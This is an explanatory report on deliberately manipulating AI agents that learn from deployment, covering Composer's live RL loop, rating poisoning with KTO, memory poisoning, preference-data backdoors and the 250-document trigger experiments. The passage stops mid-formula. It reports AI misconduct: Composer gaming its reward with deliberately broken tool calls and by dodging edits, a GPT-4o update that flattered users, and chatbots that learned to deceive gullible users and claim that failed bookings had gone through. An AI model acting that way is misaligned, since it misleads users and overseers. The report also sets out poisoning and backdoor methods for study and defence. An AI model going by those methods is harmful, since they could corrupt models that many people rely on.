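# Deliberate manipulation of AI agents that keep learning: how users, counterparties and poisoned environments could steer their values

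## How an agent learns on the job, and who can influence what it learns

An AI agent is a system built around a language model that takes actions as well as answering questions. It might edit files, run commands, book travel or bargain on someone's behalf. The model's response to any input depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. In most agents, the weights stop changing at release, so the model doesn't learn from the varied tasks it goes on to do. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) observes that this experience is wasted.

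The developer or owner of a learning agent keeps changing its weights after release, using the agent's own interactions as training data. One round of this training is an update. A saved version of the weights, which the developer can test, release or restore, is a checkpoint. Training this way helps the agent improve at the work it actually does for the people it serves. But anyone who supplies the agent's experience can influence its training, whether a customer, a supplier negotiating with it, or someone who wrote a web page it reads. Any of them may want the agent to change in ways its developer or owner does not.

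Learning on the job might change an agent's dispositions, meaning its stable tendencies to act in certain ways across situations, such as checking before deleting a file or agreeing with whoever spoke last. An agent's values, as the term is used here, are the dispositions that govern its choices between goals, with no implication that it has feelings or convictions. Dispositions can also shift gradually over many updates without anyone intending it, which researchers call drift. In poisoning, an attacker deliberately supplies experience or data chosen to make the agent learn what the attacker wants. Clean data comes from ordinary sources, with no attacker behind it. Poisoning can produce a backdoor, a learned behaviour that appears only in the presence of a particular cue, called the trigger.

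### One turn of the cycle

Composer, the coding agent in the code editor Cursor, learns in this way, and its makers have described the process in some detail. (SpaceXAI completed its purchase of Cursor's parent company in August 2026, according to tbreak.) Most of Composer's training still happens before release. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a version that began as Kimi K2.5, an openly available model with about a trillion parameters. The company trained it further on code and then by reinforcement learning on simulated coding sessions. The model attempts a task several times, each attempt receives a score, called the reward, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Cursor built the later Composer 2.5 on the same base model.

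Live training comes on top of this. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor describe the cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026). They train on real users because a simulation can reproduce a programmer's computer fairly well but the programmer rather badly, and working with real users removes that error.

The cycle starts when a programmer asks for something and Composer edits the code. The programmer keeps the edit, undoes it, or writes back annoyed. Software in the editor records these reactions, though not for every user. Under Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company may train on prompts, code and editor actions only if the user has turned "Privacy Mode" off. The company then gathers billions of tokens (fragments of words) from interactions with the current checkpoint, converts them into rewards, works out how to adjust all the weights, and produces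 a new checkpoint. Before release, it tests the checkpoint for regressions, partly with CursorBench, a collection of tasks from its own engineers' real coding sessions. If the results are good, the company releases the checkpoint to users, whose reactions feed the next cycle. Each cycle takes about five hours, so the company can release several new versions in a day.

The step from reaction to number matters most for anyone hoping to influence the result, and an earlier Cursor product gives the clearest view of it. Tab suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts or ignores. Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which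 comes to p − 0.25. A model that maximises reward will therefore speak up when it has at least a one-in-four chance of acceptance and otherwise stay silent. (The real formula also takes account of the suggestion's size and of possible jumps elsewhere in the code.) The update then follows the gradient

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a | s, θ) · R(s, a) ].

Here θ stands for the weights, s for the situation, a for the model's action, π for the probability the model gives that action, and R for the reward. For each recorded action, the formula takes the change in the weights that would make the action more likely and multiplies it by the reward. It then averages the results over all the records. Accepted actions become more probable and rejected ones less probable.

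Two things follow for a would-be manipulator. One record among N carries a weight of roughly 1/N, so a single voice counts for little in a big batch. And the user chooses the situation and, by reacting, the reward, but the model chooses the action. Accepting and rejecting can only strengthen or weaken behaviour that the model already produces now and then. (That is less of a limit than it looks, since many rounds of reinforcement can make a rare behaviour common.)

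Other designs use more of the user's own wording. Outside products like Tab, feedback is mostly text with no numerical score. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to read whatever follows each of the agent's actions, such as a user's reply, an error message or a test result, and vote +1, −1 or 0. The majority vote becomes the reward. If the reply contains a correction, such as a complaint that the agent should have checked a file first, the second model condenses it into a short hint. The system then trains the agent towards the answer it would have given with that hint. Users of such a system therefore partly dictate the agent's behaviour as well as grade it.

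In a comparison on Composer 1.5, Jackson and colleagues found that with live training, 2.28% more of the agent's edits survived in users' code and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. These gains are modest, but they can add up when each training cycle takes five hours. The same post also reports two failures, which are more relevant to this report.

Composer often has to call tools, for instance to read a file or run a command. The training system at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so those examples could never bring a negative reward. Composer learned to make broken calls on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. Cursor responded by counting broken calls as bad examples. Part of the reward also came from the edits Composer made, and it could not be penalized for code it did not write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions.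 Some clarifying questions are welcome, but the reward never made asking another one a worse choice than editing. The rate of editing fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward formula.

In both cases, ordinary use and a small gap in the scoring were enough to teach a disposition that nobody wanted, without any attacker. Jackson and colleagues are fairly hopeful about this. They argue that real users with work to finish will not put up with a model that cheats, so each exploit becomes something like a bug report. The argument has some merit, but it was monitoring of the editing rate that caught the second exploit. The argument also assumes that users' reactions reflect what they want from the product, which is not true of a manipulator.

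### Changing the weights and writing to memory

An agent can also learn without any change to its weights. Many agents keep a stored memory of notes, past attempts or user preferences, which software later adds to the model's context, the text it reads before acting. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of learning on 109 tasks in four environments, including a code repository and a database. The agent succeeded on 28.8% of tasks with no learning, 49.4% when its past attempts were replayed in context, and 51.6% when reinforcement learning on the weights was added to the replay.

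On that evidence, most of the improvement came from memory, at least over a few dozen tasks with a small model. Agents with only the replayed attempts looked fewer things up, as one would hope, but they also often skipped inspecting and verifying the task in hand. Reinforcement learning, which updated the weights, helped bring those checks back. Context had supplied knowledge of the environment, and the weight updates changed what the agent habitually did with that knowledge, which is close to what "disposition" means.

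Updating an agent's weights has a wider effect than adding an entry to its memory. A memory entry has an effect only when the software retrieves it, and it competes with other entries for limited room. Removing the entry also removes its effect. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) makes this point about users' corrections, which help only while they are in the model's context. A weight update affects how the model handles every input, including those unrelated to the experience behind the update. Mirtaheri and colleagues note that an update that helps with one task can hurt performance on others.

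Memory is also far easier to inspect than a weight update. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel et al., 2026), a benchmark for attacks on agent memory, compares snapshots of the memory from before and after a session. It finds the entries that carry a planted instruction and sorts them by whether the instruction survived word for word, in paraphrase or in fragments. Nobody can read a weight update this way, because it changes a vast number of values by tiny amounts and no single value holds the lesson. A developer who wants to know what an update taught the agent mostly has to test the new checkpoint, and the tests may miss the situations that matter.

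Bad lessons are also easier to delete from memory than from weights. Someone who finds a bad memory entry can erase it, though this is not always enough, because Yang and colleagues traced cases in which the agent had already copied the planted instruction into new entries. Weights contain no separate entry to erase. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, tells customers that it may keep using a model after deleting the data it was trained on. A developer can restore an earlier checkpoint, but the agent then loses everything it has learned since. The developer can also retrain the model without the suspect records, if it can identify them.

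None of this makes memory safer than the weights, because memory is very easy to write to. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026), a study of the personal agent OpenClaw, found that attempts to plant false knowledge in its stored files succeeded between 87.5% and 100% of the time across four leading models. An attack on the weights must first get past the scoring, the averaging and the release tests. An attack on memory can also reach the weights, since some systems periodically train the contents of memory into them.

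### Shared weights and private copies

Composer uses one set of weights for many users, so what it learns from one user can reach all of them with the next checkpoint. Alternatively, each user or organisation can have its own copy of the model or, to save resources, its own small set of extra weights attached to a shared base model. Mirtaheri and colleagues trained their agent using extra weights, so it adapts to one deployment while the base model stays the same for everyone else.

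Private copies of an agent contain the damage from manipulation, but they lose the protection of having bad data diluted by many other users' data. Jain and colleagues report that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so someone running a hundred accounts, each making a thousand requests a day, would supply about 0.025% of the total. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' agent learned the individual preferences of simulated users in about ten sessions. When the training data comes from so few people, a few bad sessions form a large part of what the agent learns from.

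The likely attacker also changes. The owner of a private copy has little reason to sabotage it, though they may well want to train away the developer's restrictions, so the danger comes mainly from the people and material the agent meets while working for its owner. With shared weights, any customer might have a motive, because the other customers are the target. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which would fall somewhere in between. Each lesson would reach fewer people than with fully shared weights, but each person who supplies one would have more influence.

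### The attacker

Security researchers use a threat model to describe what an attacker controls, knows and wants. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, gives the usual vocabulary in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The taxonomy separates a training stage, in which an attacker may tamper with data, from a deployment stage, in which an attacker can only send inputs to a finished model. This division doesn't hold for agents that keep learning. A customer of an ordinary model has what NIST calls query access. If the model learns from its queries, the same customer also controls part of the training data and, by reacting to the answers, has some influence over its labels, all without breaking into any system. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) counts any attack aimed at a model's training or fine-tuning as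 poisoning, and a learning agent remains in that phase throughout its deployment.

Three kinds of people can try to influence what an agent learns. Users write the requests and react to the results. A counterparty is a person or agent on the other side of a negotiation, trade or repeated game. They control only their own moves, but those moves affect how well the agent does and therefore what reward it receives. Choosing moves for their effect on what the agent learns is called opponent shaping. The third kind of person creates the environment the agent works on, such as a web page, code repository or tool output, and may never interact with the agent. Yang and colleagues assume an attacker who can only alter the contents of a single tool result, once. In a scheme like Wang and colleagues', where a passing test counts as success, whoever writes the tests partly determines the reward.

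None of these people can change the scoring formula or edit the weights directly. An attacker who could, whether an employee or an intruder on the training servers, would have little need to persuade the agent. Fendley and colleagues call this kind of attack model poisoning, as distinct from data poisoning.

NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, from black-box attackers, who can only use it, with grey-box attackers in between. Outsiders to a commercial learning agent are usually close to black-box, but they may still know something about how it learns. Cursor, for example, has published an outline of its training cycle, the cycle's rough timing and a simplified version of the reward. When an agent updates every few hours, an attacker can also try something, wait, and check whether the agent has changed.

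Attackers' aims vary in breadth. Fendley and colleagues separate concrete tasks, such as making a model insert a particular word, from "meta-tasks", in which the output must satisfy some concept, such as containing an insult. An attack on values is one of the broader meta-tasks, because the attacker wants the agent to favour a certain supplier, or to stop objecting to a certain sort of request, in situations the attacker cannot list beforehand.

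An attacker needs accounts, time and patience more than computing power. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) assumes a user with no special privileges who can send as many queries as the rate limits allow, and this seems a fair starting point for attacks on an agent's weights too. The attacker's influence depends on where they direct those queries, because 0.025% of all traffic may be most of the traffic on an obscure subject.

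### Where teaching ends and manipulation begins

A user who tells an agent to check the file first next time is deliberately trying to change its later behaviour, but nobody would call this an attack. So the intention to influence an agent cannot be what makes the influence manipulative. NIST defines an integrity violation as a "deliberate interference" that makes a system perform against its intended objectives and in line with the adversary's. This definition works well for the predictive systems it covers, such as spam filters, because everyone knows what they are for. A general-purpose agent's objectives are less settled, and when the agent learns from feedback, that feedback is supposed to help determine them.

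A workable definition of manipulation needs two conditions. Someone manipulates a learning agent when they choose the experience they give it for its effect on the agent's later dispositions, and when the people who are responsible for the agent or rely on it have not agreed to that effect and would reject it if they understood how it came about. Honest feedback doesn't meet the first condition, because the user is reporting what they thought of the work. Ordinary teaching meets the first but not the second, because the developer invited users to correct the agent.

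The definition does not require falsehood, because an attacker can manage without it. *OEP* (2026) describes an attack in which an ordinary user gives an agent problems with factually correct solutions, all of them odd cases. When the agent reflects on them, it forms a general rule that is wrong almost everywhere else. A check for factual accuracy passes every item. That attack works on memory, but research on training data has long recognised the same thing as clean-label poisoning, in which a human judge would find every example correctly labelled. The deception lies in the choice of examples, though teachers also choose their examples, and a good teacher often starts with a striking exception.

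The condition about consent is also open to dispute. Suppose several thousand users agree to mark down every refusal on some topic because they sincerely think the refusals are foolish. The developer may see a coordinated attack where the users see a petition. Under the definition above, which view is right depends on whether the developer's consent matters more than the users', and no technical fact settles that. Private copies raise the same question, since an owner who trains away a restriction is both the person relying on the agent and the person changing it. Bargaining is harder still, because a buyer who holds out for a low price now, partly so that the seller's agent will expect less in later deals, is using a common tactic, yet the seller never agreed to it.

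Even with the definition settled, a developer would have trouble applying it to a single record, because a sincere thumbs-down and a strategic one look the same in the log. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* points out that one user turn may not be a reliable basis for a lasting change even when nobody is trying to manipulate the agent. A developer can detect motive, if at all, from patterns across many records, such as accounts that act together or cases that lean too consistently one way.

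## Steering a shared model through user ratings

Many chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath each answer. A company that trains on these ratings gets plentiful, nearly free feedback, but it also gives every user a small influence over the weights that all users share. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) names gaming such ratings as a way to poison a model without inside access. How much a dishonest user could achieve depends on how training uses the ratings.

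### From a rating to a change in the weights

The older method of training on human opinion is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the chat model then trains against the reward model's scores. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) drops the reward model and adjusts the chat model's weights directly from the pairs. Neither method fits a thumbs-up very well, because the user has seen only one answer. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which is designed for such single ratings. It is named after the two psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses against a reference point and grow less sensitive further away from it.

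Training works by lowering a number called the loss. With its default settings, the KTO loss is

L(θ) = E[ 1 − σ( f · β · (r − z₀) ) ], where r = log( π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).

Here x is the prompt, y is the model's answer, and f is the rating, +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. As before, θ is the weights and E is an average over all the records. The current weights give the answer probability π_θ(y | x), and a reference model, normally the model before this round of training, gives it probability π_ref(y | x). So r measures how much more likely training has made the answer, and it starts at zero. The average of r over the answers the model now tends to give is z₀, which measures how far the model has moved overall. The logistic function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β, often set to 0.1, controls how quickly it flattens out.

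A thumbs-up lowers the loss if the answer becomes more probable by more than the model's general movement, and a thumbs-down does the reverse. Subtracting z₀ means that the model gains nothing from changing wholesale. It has to pick up what was good about the approved answer in particular. Each record then pushes the weights in proportion to

f · β · σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) · ∇ log π_θ(y | x), where u = f · β · (r − z₀).

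This closely resembles the gradient that Cursor published for Tab, with the rating in place of the reward. The new factor, σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), shrinks the update as r moves away from z₀ in either direction. It is largest, at 0.25, when r equals z₀, as it does for every record at the start. Suppose β is 0.1, z₀ is near zero, and training has made each of the hundred tokens in an approved answer 35% more probable. Then r is about 30, u is 3, and the factor falls to 0.045, so another thumbs-up for that answer has less than a fifth of its original effect. The factor is also small when someone approves an answer that training has already made very improbable, so that record hardly changes the model's weights. Ethayarajh and colleagues see some benefit in this, since such a rating may well be a mistake.

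They also recommend giving extra weight to whichever rating is rarer, approval or disapproval. If there is one approved answer for every ten disapproved ones, each approval should count ten to fifteen times as much as a disapproval. This is sensible when the ratings are honest, but it also multiplies the influence of anyone who deliberately supplies the rarer kind.

### What a user can do with prompts and ratings alone

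In these formulas, as with Tab, the user chooses x and f but the model writes y. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLM Hypnosis* that this restricts an attacker less than one would expect, because the prompt strongly influences the answer. Their attacker writes prompts that make the model choose at random between an ordinary answer and a false one, then approves the false one when it comes up.

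The researchers give three conditions for a useful record. Under the attacker's prompt, the model must give the desired answer reasonably often, but not every time. The prompt must also resemble an ordinary question closely enough for what the model learns to carry over to ordinary questions.

A simple calculation with two possible answers explains why steering works best when the wanted answer is neither rare nor certain. Let p be the probability of the wanted answer. A thumbs-up shifts the model towards that answer in proportion to 1 − p, because an answer that is already nearly certain has little room to become more so. Since the wanted answer appears with probability p, the expected shift per prompt is proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and about 0.01 when p is 0.01. A thumbs-down for the ordinary answer adds the same amount. Hillel and colleagues attribute the effect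 to r being near zero for prompts with intermediate p, but r starts at zero for every answer when the reference is the model before training. The effect comes from the size of ∇ log π, which varies with p. Bringing p close to 0.5 is not difficult. When Hillel and colleagues tried their prompts on GPT-5, a far more capable model than the ones they trained, it gave the wanted answer 43% of the time.

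Such calculations can't show whether what a model learns from an unusual prompt will carry over to ordinary questions, so only an experiment can settle it. The lesson could spread, because nothing confines it to the prompt that taught it. But the model could also learn a narrow habit, such as which option to pick when a prompt offers two, and still answer ordinary questions as before.

### The *LLM Hypnosis* experiments

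Hillel and colleagues worked mainly with Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with seven billion parameters. They simulated the log of a service that collects ratings. The log held 2,000 rated examples, a tenth from the attacker and the rest from a public research dataset. The attacker aimed to teach the model about an invented African animal called a wag. Afterwards, the researchers showed the model pairs of statements, one ordinary and one false, and recorded which it gave the higher probability.

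Before the attack, the model preferred the false statement 5% of the time. Training on the attacker's ratings raised this to 51%, or to 65% when the attacker's prompts also contained an ordinary question about wags. When the attacker could write the training examples directly instead of eliciting them from the model, the figure was 97%. General ability barely changed. On TinyMMLU, a short test of knowledge across school and university subjects, the model scored 63.2% before training and 62.9% after the direct version of the attack. The attacks through ratings did no noticeable damage either, so a developer who checks new checkpoints mostly for lost ability would have seen nothing wrong.

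They then invented financial news, including a one-day fall of 9% in the S&P 500 and an emergency rise in interest rates, and mixed the attacker's ratings with up to 10,000 clean ones. Only hundreds of poisoned ratings were still enough to make the model favor the false stories more than before in the two-option test. In a third experiment, the attacker approved code that contacts a web service without checking its security certificate, which leaves the connection open to interception. A few hundred ratings made the model more likely to write code with this flaw.

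These results are striking for someone with no special access, but the two-option test makes the attack look more effective than it was. A model with no preference between the two statements would score 50%. The 51% result therefore means that the attack erased the model's preference for the ordinary answer, and the 65% result means that the model leaned mildly towards the false one. Neither result shows belief in the usual sense, though the 97% result comes close.

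The paper's ICLR 2026 version, written for a machine-learning conference, includes the more natural test of asking the model open questions and reading its answers. The attacker who writes training examples directly did almost as well as before, with false claims in 93% of answers. The attacker with only prompts and ratings mostly failed. At ordinary doses, open answers about the wag and the news stories did not change. Even when the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 examples, only 16% of the answers were poisoned. The attack worked much better in the code experiment, where 60% of the model's open-ended solutions contained the flaw.

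Some of the gap between the two kinds of test may come from differences in training. For the open-ended runs, Hillel and colleagues cut the learning rate (the size of each step in training) to a fifth and trained on the data three times instead of once, to stop the model from collapsing. The settings that produced the 51% and 65% results might therefore have spoiled the model's ordinary writing, which a developer would notice.

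The abstract of the ICLR version of *LLM Hypnosis* reports that the effects persist under DPO as well as KTO. They persist at only 11% and 5%, which is thin support for calling the weakness independent of the training method. The two versions of the paper also give different doses of poisoned ratings for the same 73% success rate. The later version gives the dose as one poisoned rating per hundred clean ones. It also adds a second invented animal and a cross-check on another model, Qwen 2.5-7B. Both models are small by 2026 standards, and the test material is still limited to two animals, four news stories and one programming flaw.

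The experiments don't establish why the code flaw spread to open-ended answers when the wag did not, but p(1 − p) may explain it. Programmers often switch off the certificate check during testing, so a model trained on public code has presumably seen this many times and will sometimes do it unprompted. For an ordinary request for code, p therefore starts well above zero, and a modest push is enough to make the flaw common. An ordinary question about wags has no chance of producing the invented animal, so the same push has almost no effect.

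If this is right, it matters for attacks on values, because the dispositions an attacker might want (agreeing too readily, skipping a check, favouring one supplier) are mostly things a model already does occasionally, which makes them more like the code flaw than the wag. But a flaw in one kind of program is much narrower than a disposition that holds across situations, and Hillel and colleagues did not test for such a disposition.

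The wag was also an easy target because none of the clean ratings concerned wags, so none counteracted the attacker's. On a subject that honest users also rate, they can outweigh an attacker. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that when people disagree about two answers, a KTO update with its default weights favours the one the majority prefers. Honest ratings also gradually make the false answer so improbable that approving it has little effect. An attacker would do better on a subject that few others rate, or by steering the model in a direction that honest users already favour.

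### Earlier attacks on preference data

Earlier studies of poisoned preference data usually gave the attacker more control than a user with a thumbs-up button has. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) tests a dishonest annotator who writes harmful requests containing a trigger word and marks the more harmful of two answers as better. Poisoning 0.5% of the data reduced the reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer answer from 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. But it took about 5% for the backdoor to survive into the finished chat model. In the second stage of RLHF, the reward model grades new answers written by the chat model, so the annotator can't label them directly.

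DPO has no such second stage, and Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, found that they could plant a backdoor by poisoning as little as 0.5% of the data, against at least 4% for RLHF with its usual algorithm. This makes the weak DPO results of Hillel and colleagues a little surprising, but Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned the preference data directly, while a user with a thumbs-up button can only rate what the model writes.

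In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker even more freedom, including the ability to rewrite the approved answers so that they mentioned a company or a political subject whenever a trigger phrase appeared. They poisoned 3% of one dataset for this attack. Across the 22 models in the later version of *PoisonBench*, the average increase in mentions ranged from under 1 percentage point to about 82, and larger models were not reliably safer. A result from one model, such as Zephyr, therefore can't be assumed to hold for the others.

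Fu and colleagues also found that the logarithm of the mention rate rose roughly linearly with the poisoned share. In their fitted line for Llama-3-8b, each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the rate of Tesla mentions by about four, so 3% poison raises it from roughly 0.06% to 4.5%, while 0.1% poison raises it by only about 15% of its starting value. This suggests that small doses have small effects, although Fu and colleagues conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially. However, studies of planted documents, covered in the next section, find that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share.

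The theory is also mixed. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) notes that an attacker who can only flip existing labels is more constrained than one who can add new comparisons. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) cites a proof that even attackers who add data may need a large poisoned set. However, *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) describes how to reach the same poisoned reward function with fewer flips, and treats an annotator who controls only the labels as the most realistic attacker. A user of a live chatbot falls between these cases, because they can add any number of prompts but can't write the answers.

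### What changes in a large live service

The best public evidence on training a large live model from users' reactions comes from Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model partly on the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from the Meta AI chatbot. They first trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether an answer would earn a heart, then combined its score with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety based on annotators' judgments. In live tests with at least a million prompts for each version, a small weight on hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight three times as large raised it by 28%. The model's tone also became more positive and "bubbly". When training pushed too hard for hearts, the model began ending messages with lines such as "Bye!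 Sending Love!", which earned hearts without helping users.

Reactions can therefore change a large production model, at least when they come from the whole user base. A few dishonest accounts can supply far fewer reactions, but they may have more influence than their share of traffic suggests, because users rarely rate messages. Only about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages received a heart. At Tab's daily volume, the same rate would give 400,000 hearts. The hundred busy accounts imagined earlier, with 0.025% of the traffic, could add another 100,000 by putting a heart on every reply, which would be a fifth of the new total. A limit on how much any one account can contribute would prevent this, and any sensible company would have one. Without a limit, the rarity of hearts helps the attacker, and Han and colleagues increased the effect of each heart by raising hearts to 10% of the training examples.

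It is unknown how those hearts would affect the model. They would have to change the reward model, outweigh the helpfulness and safety rewards, and survive the stage that Rando and Tramèr found hard to get through. Hillel and colleagues' attack avoided these steps because KTO updated the weights directly from the ratings. They also acknowledge that companies may already filter out such ratings without saying so.

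User ratings would steer a shared model more easily in some directions than in others. Han and colleagues noticed that their reward model sometimes marked down proper refusals, because people seldom put a heart on a refusal. Filtering the data made only a marginal difference, so they kept the adversarial examples and relied on the safety reward to counteract the effect. As they gave hearts more weight, the model's helpfulness scores fell, and both versions trained with hearts scored lower on safety than the model trained without them. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) sketches an attack that would exploit the same tendency, in which automated accounts send borderline requests, reward permissive answers and punish refusals until the application complies with a dangerous request. The attack is untested, but it is plausible mainly because the accounts would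 add to a pressure that ordinary users already exert unintentionally.

Many learning agents don't depend on ratings. Composer learns from whether a programmer keeps an edit, and Han and colleagues list other implicit signals, such as whether the user continues the conversation or comes back the next day. An attacker can fake most of these. Someone who opens their own project and keeps every careless edit the agent makes is in effect giving it a thumbs-up. They also control the code the agent reads beforehand, so, like the attacker in *LLM Hypnosis*, they control both the agent's input and the feedback on its output.

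But every user produces implicit signals, so a hundred busy accounts would stay close to 0.025% of the total instead of reaching a fifth. Faking these signals also takes more work, because a kept edit has to be part of a believable session. However, a faked edit is harder to notice than a strange rating, which someone can review. Slow signals such as retention are probably the safest. Han and colleagues found them hard to tie to particular answers, and an attacker would have the same difficulty. These comparisons are inferred from how the signals work, since the experiments above used explicit ratings or labels. None of those experiments poisoned a system that updates as rapidly as Composer.

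### Ratings that change a model with no attacker

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) shows that repeated rounds of KTO can teach chatbots harmful behavior when some raters are merely easy to please. In its experiments, simulated users talked to a chatbot about therapy, travel bookings, risky decisions or politics. The highest-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The chatbots learned to flatter, to claim that failed bookings had gone through, and to encourage drug use.

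In one simulation where only 2% of users were gullible, the chatbot learned to recognise them and behaved badly only with them. Standard tests for sycophancy (the habit of telling people what they want to hear) barely detected the change. The behaviour was open-ended, and the chatbot learned it from ratings alone. Although the users were simulated and the models had at most 27 billion parameters, the result makes it more plausible that a small group of deliberate raters could teach a model to treat a certain kind of person differently.

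A milder case occurred in April 2025, in a model with a vast number of real users. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive decisions. By 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

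OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update had added a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It thought the ratings had probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and it did not measure how much of the change came from ratings. The episode is still good evidence that ratings can help to shift a released model's character when they reflect a common human weakness. It provides little evidence about whether a few hundred accounts could do the same, because the ratings here came from an enormous number of people who favoured the same kind of answer.

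The release tests are more worrying. OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of users, whose reactions, measured partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down, looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. A model trained on user ratings tends to pass this kind of test because the training and the test rely on the same sort of judgment. Han and colleagues similarly suggest using their heart-predicting reward model to decide which versions to release, although they would combine it with separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety. If an attacker has distorted the ratings, a check based on them may be distorted too. OpenAI caught its mistake within days because the flattery was obvious to people all over the world, but far fewer people would have seen a change confined to one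 obscure subject.

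## Planting hidden triggers with a small number of examples

A backdoor hides a planted change from almost all of a model's users, because few will include the trigger by chance. The trigger could be a nonsense phrase, a person's name or a comment in a file. A developer testing a new checkpoint has no reason to include it either, and will find nothing wrong without it.

### Why training ties a behaviour to a rare cue

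A toy model chooses between a normal answer and the attacker's answer. The log-odds of the attacker's answer are b + w·t, where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it is not, b is the model's general leaning, and w is what the trigger adds. Under the usual training loss, each example shifts b in proportion to y − p and w in proportion to (y − p)·t, where y is 1 if the example contains the attacker's answer and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability that the model currently gives that answer.

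Ordinary examples push b down and leave w unchanged, because none of them contains the trigger (t = 0). The attacker's examples push both up. Ordinary examples are far more numerous, so b stays low, but w depends on how many poisoned examples the model has seen and hardly at all on the amount of clean data. A real model has no single weight reserved for the trigger, so clean training does disturb the association somewhat, and planted behaviour can fade. But if nobody else uses the trigger, clean examples seldom contradict the association directly.

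The main measure of a backdoor is its attack success rate, the share of inputs containing the trigger that produce the planted behaviour. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) also uses a false triggering rate, the share of clean inputs that produce the same behaviour. Stealth can refer to the poisoned data or to the poisoned model. Fendley and colleagues measure the two separately, since a backdoor that nobody could find in the finished model may still have come from very odd-looking training examples. Persistence is how well the behaviour survives later conditions, especially further training on clean data.

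### The 250-document experiments

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger training sets protect a model by diluting the poison. The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They usually used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the most out of a computing budget, so the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text at random. The planted behaviour was to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, which is harmless and easy to measure during training. To separate the effect of more text from that of a bigger model, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. Three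 runs of each combination produced 72 models.

The attack failed with 100 documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens and 0.0035% of the smallest model's. Souly and colleagues counted the attack as successful if perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 or 500 documents, perplexity rose by more than 200.

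They then resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%, and again the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen.

Fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a language model into an assistant, is closer to what a learning agent goes through. Souly and colleagues used poisoned examples to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. They needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's public service, to answer in German after a trigger. Somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

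The word "near" in their title has a fairly exact meaning. For the GPT-3.5 experiment, they fitted the formula

ASR = (2/n)^(0.9^β),

where ASR is the attack success rate, n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. Rearranged, it gives

β = ln[ ln(1/ASR) / ln(n/2) ] / ln 0.9,

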